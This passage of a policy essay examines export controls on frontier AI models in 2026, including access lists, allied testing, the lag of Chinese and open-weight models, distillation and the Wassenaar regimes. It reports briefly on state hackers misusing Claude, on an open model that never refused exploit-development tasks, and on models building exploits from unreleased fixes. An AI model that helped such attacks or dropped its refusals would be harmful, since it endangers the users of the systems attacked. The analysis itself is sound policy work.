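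The main reply is that much hostile intent exists before any denial of access. American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies in 2014, eight years before the chip controls. In 2026 Anthropic found that a group whose methods and targets matched those of Russian state espionage had used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and had stolen designs from makers of drone parts. The war in Ukraine explains that choice of targets, and better access to American models would not have removed the motive and would probably have made the spying easier.

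The objection is stronger when a recipient's intentions depend on how it is treated. An intelligence service's intentions probably depend on this very little, but those of an ally, or of a government choosing between American and Chinese suppliers, may depend on it a great deal. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) argues that restrictions that are too broad or unpredictable may push allies to build their own systems or move closer to China. The objection is therefore weak against a control on named military intelligence units and much stronger against the June order, which applied to every foreigner and gave no reason.

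### Trusted partners, and the order in which allies get access

A government can also list the organisations it trusts to use a model and refuse everyone else, instead of trying to identify threats. But this shuts out unlisted organisations even if nobody has any reason to suspect them.

In June 2026 control of these lists began to move from companies to the American government. At the start of the month, Anthropic was extending Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. The list Lutnick approved on 26 June had more than 100 companies and institutions, all American, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). The approval covered the foreign employees of listed organisations, so within two weeks Commerce had moved from judging people by nationality to judging them by employer.

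In July, CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI would need government approval for their partner lists, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official replied that the government does not approve AI releases and that companies take part voluntarily. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons to give users different levels of access but, like the critics of the secret threshold, questions the lack of published criteria and of an appeal process. It contrasts the American arrangement with the European Union's AI Act, which gives regulators access to models under published legal powers.

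In September, Britain learned that a good record does not guarantee early access to American models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute had been the only non-American government body with access to an earlier Mythos model for safety testing. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had also tested Fable before release. Yet on 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

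*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports a senior American official as saying that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared models with partners. The official said the American review came first "because they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK institute, saying it was available only to a set of American organisations. According to Mint, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did reach the institute before its public release, which is consistent with the official's account if American testers had seen it first.

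The official's explanation did not depend on any of the four judgements, and nobody suggested that Britain would misuse the models, pass them on or lose them. The United States wanted to go first, because a model that finds new flaws gives whoever holds it time to repair their own systems before others can look for the same weaknesses. This makes some sense even between allies, since the institute tests models with their safeguards off and would see what they can do to software that Americans use. But the delay also held back a larger team that might have found problems Washington missed. The Star reports that the British institute has £360 million of government money, while CAISI was due to receive about $10 million this year.

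On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes this as a reversal of the American request. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the only model Narayan named as being tested by the institute was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

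Chicago Policy Review proposes a written framework that would tell allies what determines their level of access, when the United States can restrict it and how they are protected from losing it suddenly. In return, allies with the best access would commit to common cybersecurity standards, incident reporting, controls on end users and limits on onward transfer. Those commitments would give Washington evidence of how allies protect the technology and whether they pass it on. They would not determine who gets access first, so an ally that met every condition could still have to wait for an American review unless the framework also set a time limit.

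## Foreign availability: whether a control still denies anything

A government that Washington refuses, or keeps waiting, can look for a comparable model elsewhere. If it finds one, an American company loses a customer and the control no longer denies that government the capability. The term for this in export control law is foreign availability. Under the EAR, it exists when a country can in fact get an item of comparable quality from a non-US source, in quantities large enough to make the American control ineffective.

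Published weights easily meet the quantity test because anyone can copy the file, although running a large model still takes expensive computers. Comparable quality is harder to establish because two models can score the same on a mathematics test but differ greatly in their ability to break into networks.

### The outsiders' lag

Frontier capabilities spread within months, so the useful question is when a comparable model will appear elsewhere. The outsiders' lag is the time between a capability's first appearance within the control's reach and when a supplier outside it can provide something comparable. If the lag is L months and a government imposes its control d months after the capability first appears, the control can deny the capability for at most L − d months.

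Commerce acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, so the delay was almost zero. If outsiders trail by six or seven months at hacking, as one recent estimate suggests, the order could have kept comparable abilities from them until about the turn of the year. It lasted eighteen days, roughly a tenth of that time. For the flaws in the Amazon report, the lag was already zero, because Kimi K2.7 and other weaker models could find them too.

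The lag also depends on who the outsider is. Most estimates compare models that anyone can buy or download, but a Chinese intelligence service might get a model from a Chinese company months before a criminal could download it.

Some foreign availability exists regardless of export controls. Chinese developers were competing with American ones long before the June order. But a control can also create availability if the customers it cuts off pay a rival supplier or their governments build a substitute. Withholding chips should make foreign developers lag further behind, though controls may also reduce that lag by giving other countries a reason to invest.

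### How far behind Chinese and open-weight models are

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, estimates how far Chinese models lag American ones with a method that educators developed for exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, then looks for the date when the best American model had the same ability as the Chinese one.

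In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way and scored it at 800 points, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index and compares dates to measure the gap between Chinese and American models and, separately, between open-weight and closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies the same approach to hacking alone. The Decoder reports an estimate of the hacking gap from Britain's AISI, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives one from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser.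 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that Chinese open-weight model with older American ones, and the lags for it below are the intervals between release dates.

| Source | Date | What trails what | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data from 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese models behind American, in general | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, in general | About 8 months |
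| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed, in general | 4 months on average since January |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 behind American models | About 6 months in general, 4 at hacking |
| AISI, in The Decoder | By July 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed, at hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September 2026 | Open-weight models behind the frontier, in general | 3 to 6 months |
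| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 behind closed models, at hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of tests explains some of the spread. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, whereas CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Private tests are a better guide to new work, since public ones may be in a model's training data. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the export controls, but it fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

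Percentage gaps can also mislead when leading models bunch together near the top of a test, because a small difference in score can then hide a long delay. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3 per cent in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. The October figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on LiveBench, a set of puzzles and tasks. Tom's Hardware cites a different index from November, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47.

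The lag also rises and falls with release dates. If a developer publishes a major model every six months while its rivals keep improving, its lag can grow by nearly a month each month until the next release. After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, the American Enterprise Institute's Ryan Fedasiuk argued that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The model had beaten Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on one index and trailed only the newest American models. In *On Kimi K3*, the AI commentator thezvi estimated that it was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. The November scores fit the second view better, although the index's publisher had recently changed its method.

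Most of these estimates put the lag at four to eight months. That is long enough for a control to deny something, but if the rule takes five months to write, little of the lag may remain.

### Why a lag on one dangerous skill can differ

A general estimate of the lag averages over mathematics, science, programming and other skills, but a government that fears cyberattacks needs to know the lag at hacking. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 at hacking, so a government relying on its general lag would have overestimated how long a control denied hacking ability by about two months. Kimi K3, by contrast, came close to the frontier on general rankings, but UK AISI and CAISI found it well behind at writing exploits.

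Developers choose which skills to train most heavily, and this alone can make the two lags diverge. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness. American developers try to block answers that contain attack code, so distillation might transfer ordinary programming ability much better than the ability to write exploits.

An average hacking score can also hide differences between models on the step that matters most. The testing company Vals had models attack two simulated corporate networks, according to a Romanian report, Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which only approved users can get, achieved about 81 per cent of the objectives, and a DeepSeek model that anyone can download achieved 73 per cent. In the harder scenario, where the attacker had to pass from one company's network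 into another's, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek 21. DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 an attempt, against $17 to $46 for the OpenAI model, so an attacker could afford many more tries with it.

The lag is shorter for attackers because the public cannot switch off the American models' outer safeguards as CAISI did. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused during ten tasks that required developing an exploit. A criminal may find a weaker model that complies more useful than a stronger one that usually refuses.

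### Whether chip controls lengthened the lag

BIS began restricting advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, so it cannot show what the lag was before the controls. The lag has not grown steadily since then. By AISI's estimate, open-weight models trailed by six to ten months at hacking at the start of 2025 and by four to seven months in 2026. Robert Lea, who wrote the Bloomberg Intelligence analysis, thinks the narrowing raises questions about how useful the chip controls are.

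The trend is only weak evidence against the controls, because the gap might have closed altogether without them. Chinese companies could rent chips abroad until November 2026, and some obtained smuggled chips, so the controls restricted computing power less than one would expect from their text.

China has much less AI computing power than the United States. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. They also find that new capacity doubles every nine months. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months.

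If both effects continue and reach both countries equally, these figures imply that a country's effective computing power doubles roughly every 4.2 months. China would need nearly three doublings to make up a sevenfold shortage, which would put it about twelve months behind. Most measured lags are much shorter. Part of the difference is probably an artefact, since American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, and the 10 per cent figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Good engineering and distillation could account for some of the rest.

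More direct evidence comes from the companies' own plans. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, appeared shortly after the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November. Moonshot trains its models on rented computers, mostly overseas. One source said the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses that access entirely, and that computers in China could not make up the shortfall. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. The Information had earlier reported that Moonshot scrapped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre.

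These forecasts come from people with reasons to stress their difficulties, but they are specific and the mechanism is plausible. If the interval between Moonshot's releases did double while American companies kept their pace, its lag just before each new release could be six months longer than now. China's electricity supply would not prevent this. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but argues that it still lacks the advanced chips and memory needed to turn that power into useful computation.

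The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to replace what they cannot buy. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, and DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. Chinese chips are still inferior to Nvidia's. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT has half the memory of Nvidia's Rubin chip and moves data to and from it at about a fifth of the speed. A control that lengthens the lag for several years might shorten it later if Chinese chips improve faster than they would have with Nvidia's still on sale.

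### The dispute over distillation

In September 2026, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it suspected were part of distillation campaigns, according to The Business Times. It blamed several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI has also accused people linked to Moonshot of distillation. In July, Moonshot denied that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, telling China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Several other leading Chinese laboratories also deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

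Both sides have a stake in the dispute. In July, Anthropic and OpenAI were lobbying in Washington over Chinese open-weight models, which compete with their own products. Outsiders cannot inspect the two companies' logs, and an account that asks a model many questions may belong to a researcher or a software company. However, one of the Reuters sources said that American safeguards had slowed Moonshot's development and that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google and Meta models instead. This does not strictly contradict Moonshot, which denied only that distillation explained Kimi K3's performance, since a developer can both improve its architecture and copy some of its training data.

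The size of the effect is uncertain. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. According to one source, safeguards against distillation had partly caused a delay, and the new limits on computing power could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Together, the two causes would delay the release by at least two to four months. Tom's Hardware suggests that the general gap, now three to six months, could grow to nine if distillation becomes much harder, but does not explain how it reached that figure.

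Distillation alone cannot easily produce a model better than the one it copies, so it shortens the lag of foreign models without removing it. It also makes some foreign availability depend on American companies' own products. Better detection of bulk copying can lengthen the lag without restricting ordinary foreign users.

### When the knowledge was already abroad

US export controls on encryption in the 1990s show what happens when the lag is close to zero. The government classified strong encryption as a munition because it feared foreign adversaries would use it to hide communications from American intelligence. For most of the decade, companies could freely export mass-market software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke one such key in eight days on idle computers.

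When the United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, the methods behind it were already in academic journals, and programmers abroad could implement them without American help. Phil Zimmermann's free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad after its release in 1991. In 1995 MIT Press published its source code as a book, because the export rules did not cover printed matter. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors for no benefit, and by 2000 the government had removed most of the restrictions.

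The controls did have some effect. Many foreign users had weak encryption for years because it came with the American browsers they used, and few looked for something better. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could still force many websites and browsers to fall back on the weak encryption, which endangered Americans as well.

Once a model's weights are published, anyone can copy them, as happened with the encryption software PGP in the 1990s. Controlling those weights would repeat the mistake the United States made then, when it restricted exports of encryption software that was already available abroad. The most capable closed models are harder to reproduce, because doing so takes computing power and experience as well as knowledge of how they are trained. Controls on their weights or on hosted access can therefore deny foreign users those capabilities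 for a while.

### How countries respond to being cut off

At the G7 summit in June 2026, French President Macron discussed the order to Anthropic at a lunch with President Trump and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The National Law Review, he argued that the United States' ability to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and American AI companies.

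#### Chinese open-weight models

Chinese open-weight models are the quickest replacement, because a user can download one and keep it. The National Law Review reports that in mid-2026 Chinese models processed about 61 per cent of the text on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models. Users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion times, and about 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on Qwen.

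This shift was under way long before the June order, and price explains much of it. On five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the American model closest to it in ability. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to change suppliers. The order did not cause most of the shift. At most, it gave companies another reason to switch, and many had already done so.

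Washington may try to restrict this alternative too. In July, reports that it was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models drew a letter on behalf of 179 founders and companies, followed by a joint statement from firms including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The firms argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent countries to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights, and computers that can run them, in case a download site stops offering a model.

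#### Galileo and the GPS signal

The mere possibility of denial may lead an ally to build its own alternative, as happened with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They expect a similar reaction to controls on AI, because no American assurance can be fully credible.

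Galileo did not offer its first services until December 2016, however, so Europe still depended on GPS for more than fifteen years after the signal improved. Europe also wanted a civilian system and an industry to go with it, so fear of denial was only one motive. A navigation system that arrives fifteen years late is still useful because it does much the same job as the original, whereas a frontier model that arrives even two years late competes with models several generations newer.

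#### What sovereign AI can give a middle power

Governments use the term "sovereign AI" for anything from a national data centre to a domestically trained frontier model. Almost none of them can afford to train a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020 and should pass a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion. The European Union hopes to build four or five clusters of about that size, while one American cluster, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, already has about 550,000 chips.

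Money does not remove the dependence either. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested about $148 billion since early 2024, but its chips are American, and it had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Its K2 Think model and Singapore's flagship model, SEA-LION, are both built on Alibaba's Qwen.

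Smaller aims are much more realistic. For tens of millions of dollars, or a few hundred million at most, a government can build computers that run open-weight or licensed models for its ministries, hospitals and power companies. It can adapt an open-weight model to its own language for a few million. Much defensive security work, such as sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which flaws to fix first, does not need the newest model. A country with these things could not match the frontier, but it would still have a working service if an American order cut off its access to foreign models.

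Sovereign AI thus does little to shorten the outsiders' lag, which depends mainly on China. But it reduces what a country loses during the lag, and so reduces the pressure Washington can apply by threatening to withdraw access.

### China as a supplier and a possible denier

In mid-2026, Chinese companies were expanding foreign access to their models while Washington was restricting access to American ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order to Anthropic, under a licence that lets almost anyone use and modify it. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a month later and then published its weights. Z.ai could hardly have prepared its release in response to the order, but the timing made Chinese suppliers look more dependable.

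Beijing could also cut off that supply. It already requires licences to export some AI technology, including personalised recommendation algorithms, which it added to its control list in 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that it might restrict future models, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. Companies can also choose to withhold their models. Alibaba offers its larger Qwen 4 model only through an API, according to Tom's Hardware, so customers who built on earlier Qwen models cannot download it.

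A Chinese restriction would not erase weights already copied abroad, but it would cut off later improvements. The copies would fall further behind each month, and how far outsiders lagged would then depend on the next best open-weight developer. American companies such as Thinking Machines Lab publish capable small models, but the strongest open-weight models are still Chinese.

### Denial and the denier's lead

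Some critics argue that denying access to American models weakens the lead it is meant to protect. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and rely on investors' confidence to pay for enormous training runs. Customers who fear another order may switch to rivals and strengthen them. Woodward and Rogoyski draw on research on economic coercion to argue that coercion drives others to find a way out, and that repeated coercion speeds this up.

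The loss to American companies would be real, but it is less clear that Chinese developers would gain enough to catch up. Users who run a downloaded model on their own computers may pay its developer nothing. Lea expects that a domestic price war could keep China's AI industry unprofitable until 2030. The order also lasted only eighteen days, too short to reveal any effect on the gap.

The lead also depends on foreign researchers, whom the order shut out of their own employer's models for two weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. But Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, of whom 87 were still at one in 2025.

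Supporters of controls reply that even a few months of denial can be valuable. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a lead over China gives democracies room to slow down and make AI safer. With a six-month lead, they can pause for up to six months without falling behind. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for this, and nobody had a clear answer. She suspects that anxiety about China would make any lead seem too small, so the time might never be used.

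The case is stronger for cybersecurity, where a head start lets defenders repair flaws first. Mediafax reproduces a summary of a paper on thirteen large American firms, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, that received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Compared with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic had barred, they disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month. Their own security teams went from finding about four flaws a month to finding 32.

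These figures probably overstate the benefit, because Anthropic chose the firms and Chinese technology companies may differ from them in many other ways. When the researchers compared the chosen firms with 26 large firms outside China, the increase shrank to about 40 per cent. That is still substantial, although the paper counts only the flaws that firms disclosed.

Finding a flaw protects users only after its owner fixes it and they install the fix. If those steps take P months, the delay helps only when L − d is greater than P. Installation is often the slowest step, and publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

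A head start that only Americans receive can still benefit foreigners, because they use many of the same products and get the same updates. But a foreign hospital may also depend on software that a small local company wrote and no American firm has examined. If the control keeps a capable model from both the hospital and the software company, the flaws in that software will still be there when the head start ends and attackers get a model that can find them.

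## Multilateral regimes and the rule of consensus

Refusing a licence achieves little if another supplier makes the sale. Since the 1970s the main suppliers of weapons-related goods have tried to prevent this through four multilateral regimes. Each regime includes most of the important suppliers in its field. The members agree common control lists by consensus, so any one of them can block a change. Each government applies the lists through its own laws and licensing officials, under a political commitment to the other members rather than a treaty obligation.

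### The four regimes

Seven suppliers founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control exports of nuclear material, equipment and technology after India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological weapons, began in 1985 after UN investigators found that the makers of chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War had bought ingredients and equipment from Western countries. The G7 countries created the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to control exports of missiles and drones that could deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its members almost always refuse to export the largest ones, which can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

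The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the West's cold war embargo on the Soviet bloc. It covers conventional arms and many dual-use goods, including lasers and computers, so it is the most natural place for a control on AI models. The membership figures below come from Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*, a chapter on developments in 2023.

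| Regime | Participants | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 | Member | Member |
| Australia Group | 43, including the EU | Outside | Outside |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 35 | Member | Outside |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 42 | Member | Outside |

### From a proposal to a licence

A member government can propose new wording for Wassenaar's control list, for example to cover ceramic composites, which keep their strength at the temperatures inside a jet engine. The Experts Group, a standing body that deals with the lists, examines the proposal. The members consider, among other things, whether countries outside the Arrangement also supply the item and whether governments can control it effectively. The plenary of all 42 governments then decides. It normally meets once a year, in December, so a proposal that fails has to wait another year. Adding a new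 technology can take up to three years, according to *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

The plenary of 3 and 4 December 2025 updated the entries on ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). Members then had to put the change into national law. In the European Union, member state officials discussed the new list in January and April 2026. The European Commission announced its draft in September, and the European Parliament and the member states then had two months to object. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* lists composites reinforced with mullite, a heat-resistant ceramic, among the additions.

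The EU published the final regulation on 19 November 2026, according to the software company AEB's *Check your material master*, nearly a year after the plenary. The two previous updates also took just over eleven months, judging by the publication dates in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Other members can be much slower. The United States took almost eight years to apply the 2013 controls on intrusion software.

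A German manufacturer with an order from Brazil for the composites now has to apply for a licence. German officials decide the application, and neither the other members nor Wassenaar's small secretariat in Vienna can overrule them.

### What members owe each other

Under the founding rules in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), members agree to control everything on the common lists and to tell each other about some of the licences they refuse. They report refusals for ordinary dual-use items in bulk, twice a year, and refusals for items on a shorter, sensitive list individually, within 60 days. They also report, in bulk, the sensitive exports they approve. These reporting duties cover only exports to non-members. Because Russia is a member, a government that refuses a licence for an export to a Russian company does not have to report it, and Russia is entitled to see what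 the others report.

No member has to follow another's refusal. If Germany refuses to allow the sale of a sensitive item to a Brazilian company and Italy approves essentially the same sale two years later, Italy only has to tell the other members within 60 days of the approval, by which time the goods may have left. The Australia Group is stricter, since it expects a member to consult the government that refused before approving the same sale.

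Members disagree on how binding the dual-use list is. In a footnote to the founding rules, Russia and Ukraine describe it as a reference list that helps governments choose which goods to control. France shared that reservation until 2009.

In 2018 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the circuits on the most advanced chips, from the Dutch company ASML. The machine was on the Wassenaar list, but this only meant that ASML needed a Dutch licence, which was a matter of national discretion. The United States reportedly campaigned to stop the Dutch government from granting the licence, according to The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026), a South China Morning Post report. Washington had to persuade the Dutch directly because Wassenaar gave it no vote on the decision.

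### What consensus buys, and what it costs

A wide membership leaves a refused buyer with fewer other suppliers. Wassenaar includes nearly all the developed Western countries as well as Russia, India and Türkiye. Its rules also apply to items regardless of destination, and under its founding document the Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Governments that would never join an American embargo on China can therefore take part.

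The regimes' most durable benefit may be their common control lists. The EU builds its own list from them, and CSIS notes that Taiwan, Singapore and Israel, all outside Wassenaar, have adopted similar controls. Exporters in Singapore and Sweden can thus classify the same laser in much the same way. China has also taken some of its controls, including those on drones, from the Wassenaar list. György Molnár, the head of Wassenaar's secretariat, told a conference in August 2026 that the lists were "a public good", open to any country, and that the Arrangement holds regular discussions with 45 partner countries (Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*).

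A drawback of consensus is that members can agree on a list of controlled goods without agreeing on whom to deny them to. In 2000 William Reinsch, then in charge of US export controls, told a Senate hearing that the most advanced industrial economies in the Wassenaar Arrangement saw China as "an important market, not a threat". Consensus also tends to favour narrow changes, because 42 governments with different industries and enemies must all accept a proposal.

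For AI, the first of these benefits is smaller than usual, because the main supplier beyond American control is China. Accounts differ on whether China ever applied to join the Wassenaar Arrangement. SIPRI reports that it applied in the 2000s and that the application stalled over its proliferation record, while a diplomat in Vienna told the South China Morning Post that it had never applied. Both accounts say that China sought to join the Missile Technology Control Regime, which did not admit it.

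If China joined Wassenaar, it would gain a veto. It already has one in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where it has long opposed India's application.

### Russia's veto since 2022

Wassenaar's members keep their deliberations confidential, so most accounts of Russian vetoes come from governments whose proposals failed, but these accounts are consistent. Russia reportedly blocked American proposals to control certain quantum technologies. In 2023 the Dutch trade minister planned to propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment but thought consensus unlikely because Russia might block them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which explains its 2025 control list, said the regimes had agreed few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour after its invasion of Ukraine.

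Wassenaar members still agree on less contentious items. In 2022, months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Wassenaar Arrangement*. In 2023 they added controls on equipment for making certain electronic components. In 2024 they updated the controls on intrusion software and on systems for monitoring internet traffic, but again failed to agree on quantum computing.

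The Arrangement's 2025 plenary revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes. It also removed controls on some temperature sensors and underwater lights that members no longer considered militarily significant. The chair's statement mentioned no new control on quantum computers, advanced chips or AI. The next plenary was due in December 2026.

The blockage also affects who runs the regimes and who may join them. Brockmann and Héau found that Russia accepted very few countries as chairs, which helps explain why Brazil led both the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group during much of the same period. Neither regime could agree on a public statement in 2022 or 2023. Wassenaar has fared better and continued to rotate its chair, from India to Italy, Japan and South Korea.

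The Wassenaar Arrangement has admitted no new members since India in 2017. Montenegro began its application about ten years ago, and its government blames Russia for obstructing new members, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), which republished a Radio Free Europe report. One participant has also blocked Albania, but the European Commission did not say which.

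Proposals could be slow before 2022, and the United States, as well as Russia, has weakened the process. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced its contact with foreign governments. An American proposal on AI would need American officials at those meetings to explain and defend it.

The Australia Group gives some idea of how a regime works without Russia. At its June 2026 plenary, members updated their common lists and criticised Russia by name over chemical weapons, according to the chair's statement (Australia Group, 2026). The comparison is imperfect because nearly every government condemns chemical weapons, but governments do not agree in the same way about advanced computing.

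European governments have begun to adopt the blocked items on their own. In May 2024 EU ministers promised to work on writing controls into EU law "where formal adoption is blocked by Russia", according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024). A year later all the member states told the Commission that they had accepted extra commitments, and in September 2025 the Commission added the items to the EU list. They included quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits, as WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) reports. Wassenaar was still useful, because governments used its meetings to discuss the technical details of controls that they later adopted themselves.

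### Why the others cannot expel Russia

Wassenaar's founding rules include a procedure for admitting countries but none for removing them. Since every decision needs consensus, Russia would have to agree to its own expulsion. It has no reason to agree or to leave voluntarily. CSIS argues that membership preserves Russia's international standing and lets it block proposals that would harm its economic or security interests.

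Members could informally refuse to work with Russia, but CSIS warns that several other countries might leave with it. The other governments could also abandon Wassenaar and start again, as CoCom's members did in 1994. That would be disruptive now, because many countries' laws rely on Wassenaar's lists. Proposals for a "Wassenaar minus one" are meant to keep the lists without Russia's veto.

### The suppliers' club objection

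Countries outside the regimes have long complained that a club of rich suppliers decides which technology poorer countries may buy. China raises this complaint in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament and international security, and several developing countries have supported it. China and its supporters argue that the regimes unduly restrict exports for peaceful purposes, and want a different approach to controlling trade. In 2021 the General Assembly adopted a China-sponsored resolution on peaceful uses of technology, although the United States and most of its allies voted against it.

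In 2022, China's foreign ministry accused "certain countries" of trying to turn the regimes into a new CoCom and said that the regimes still lacked inclusiveness and transparency.

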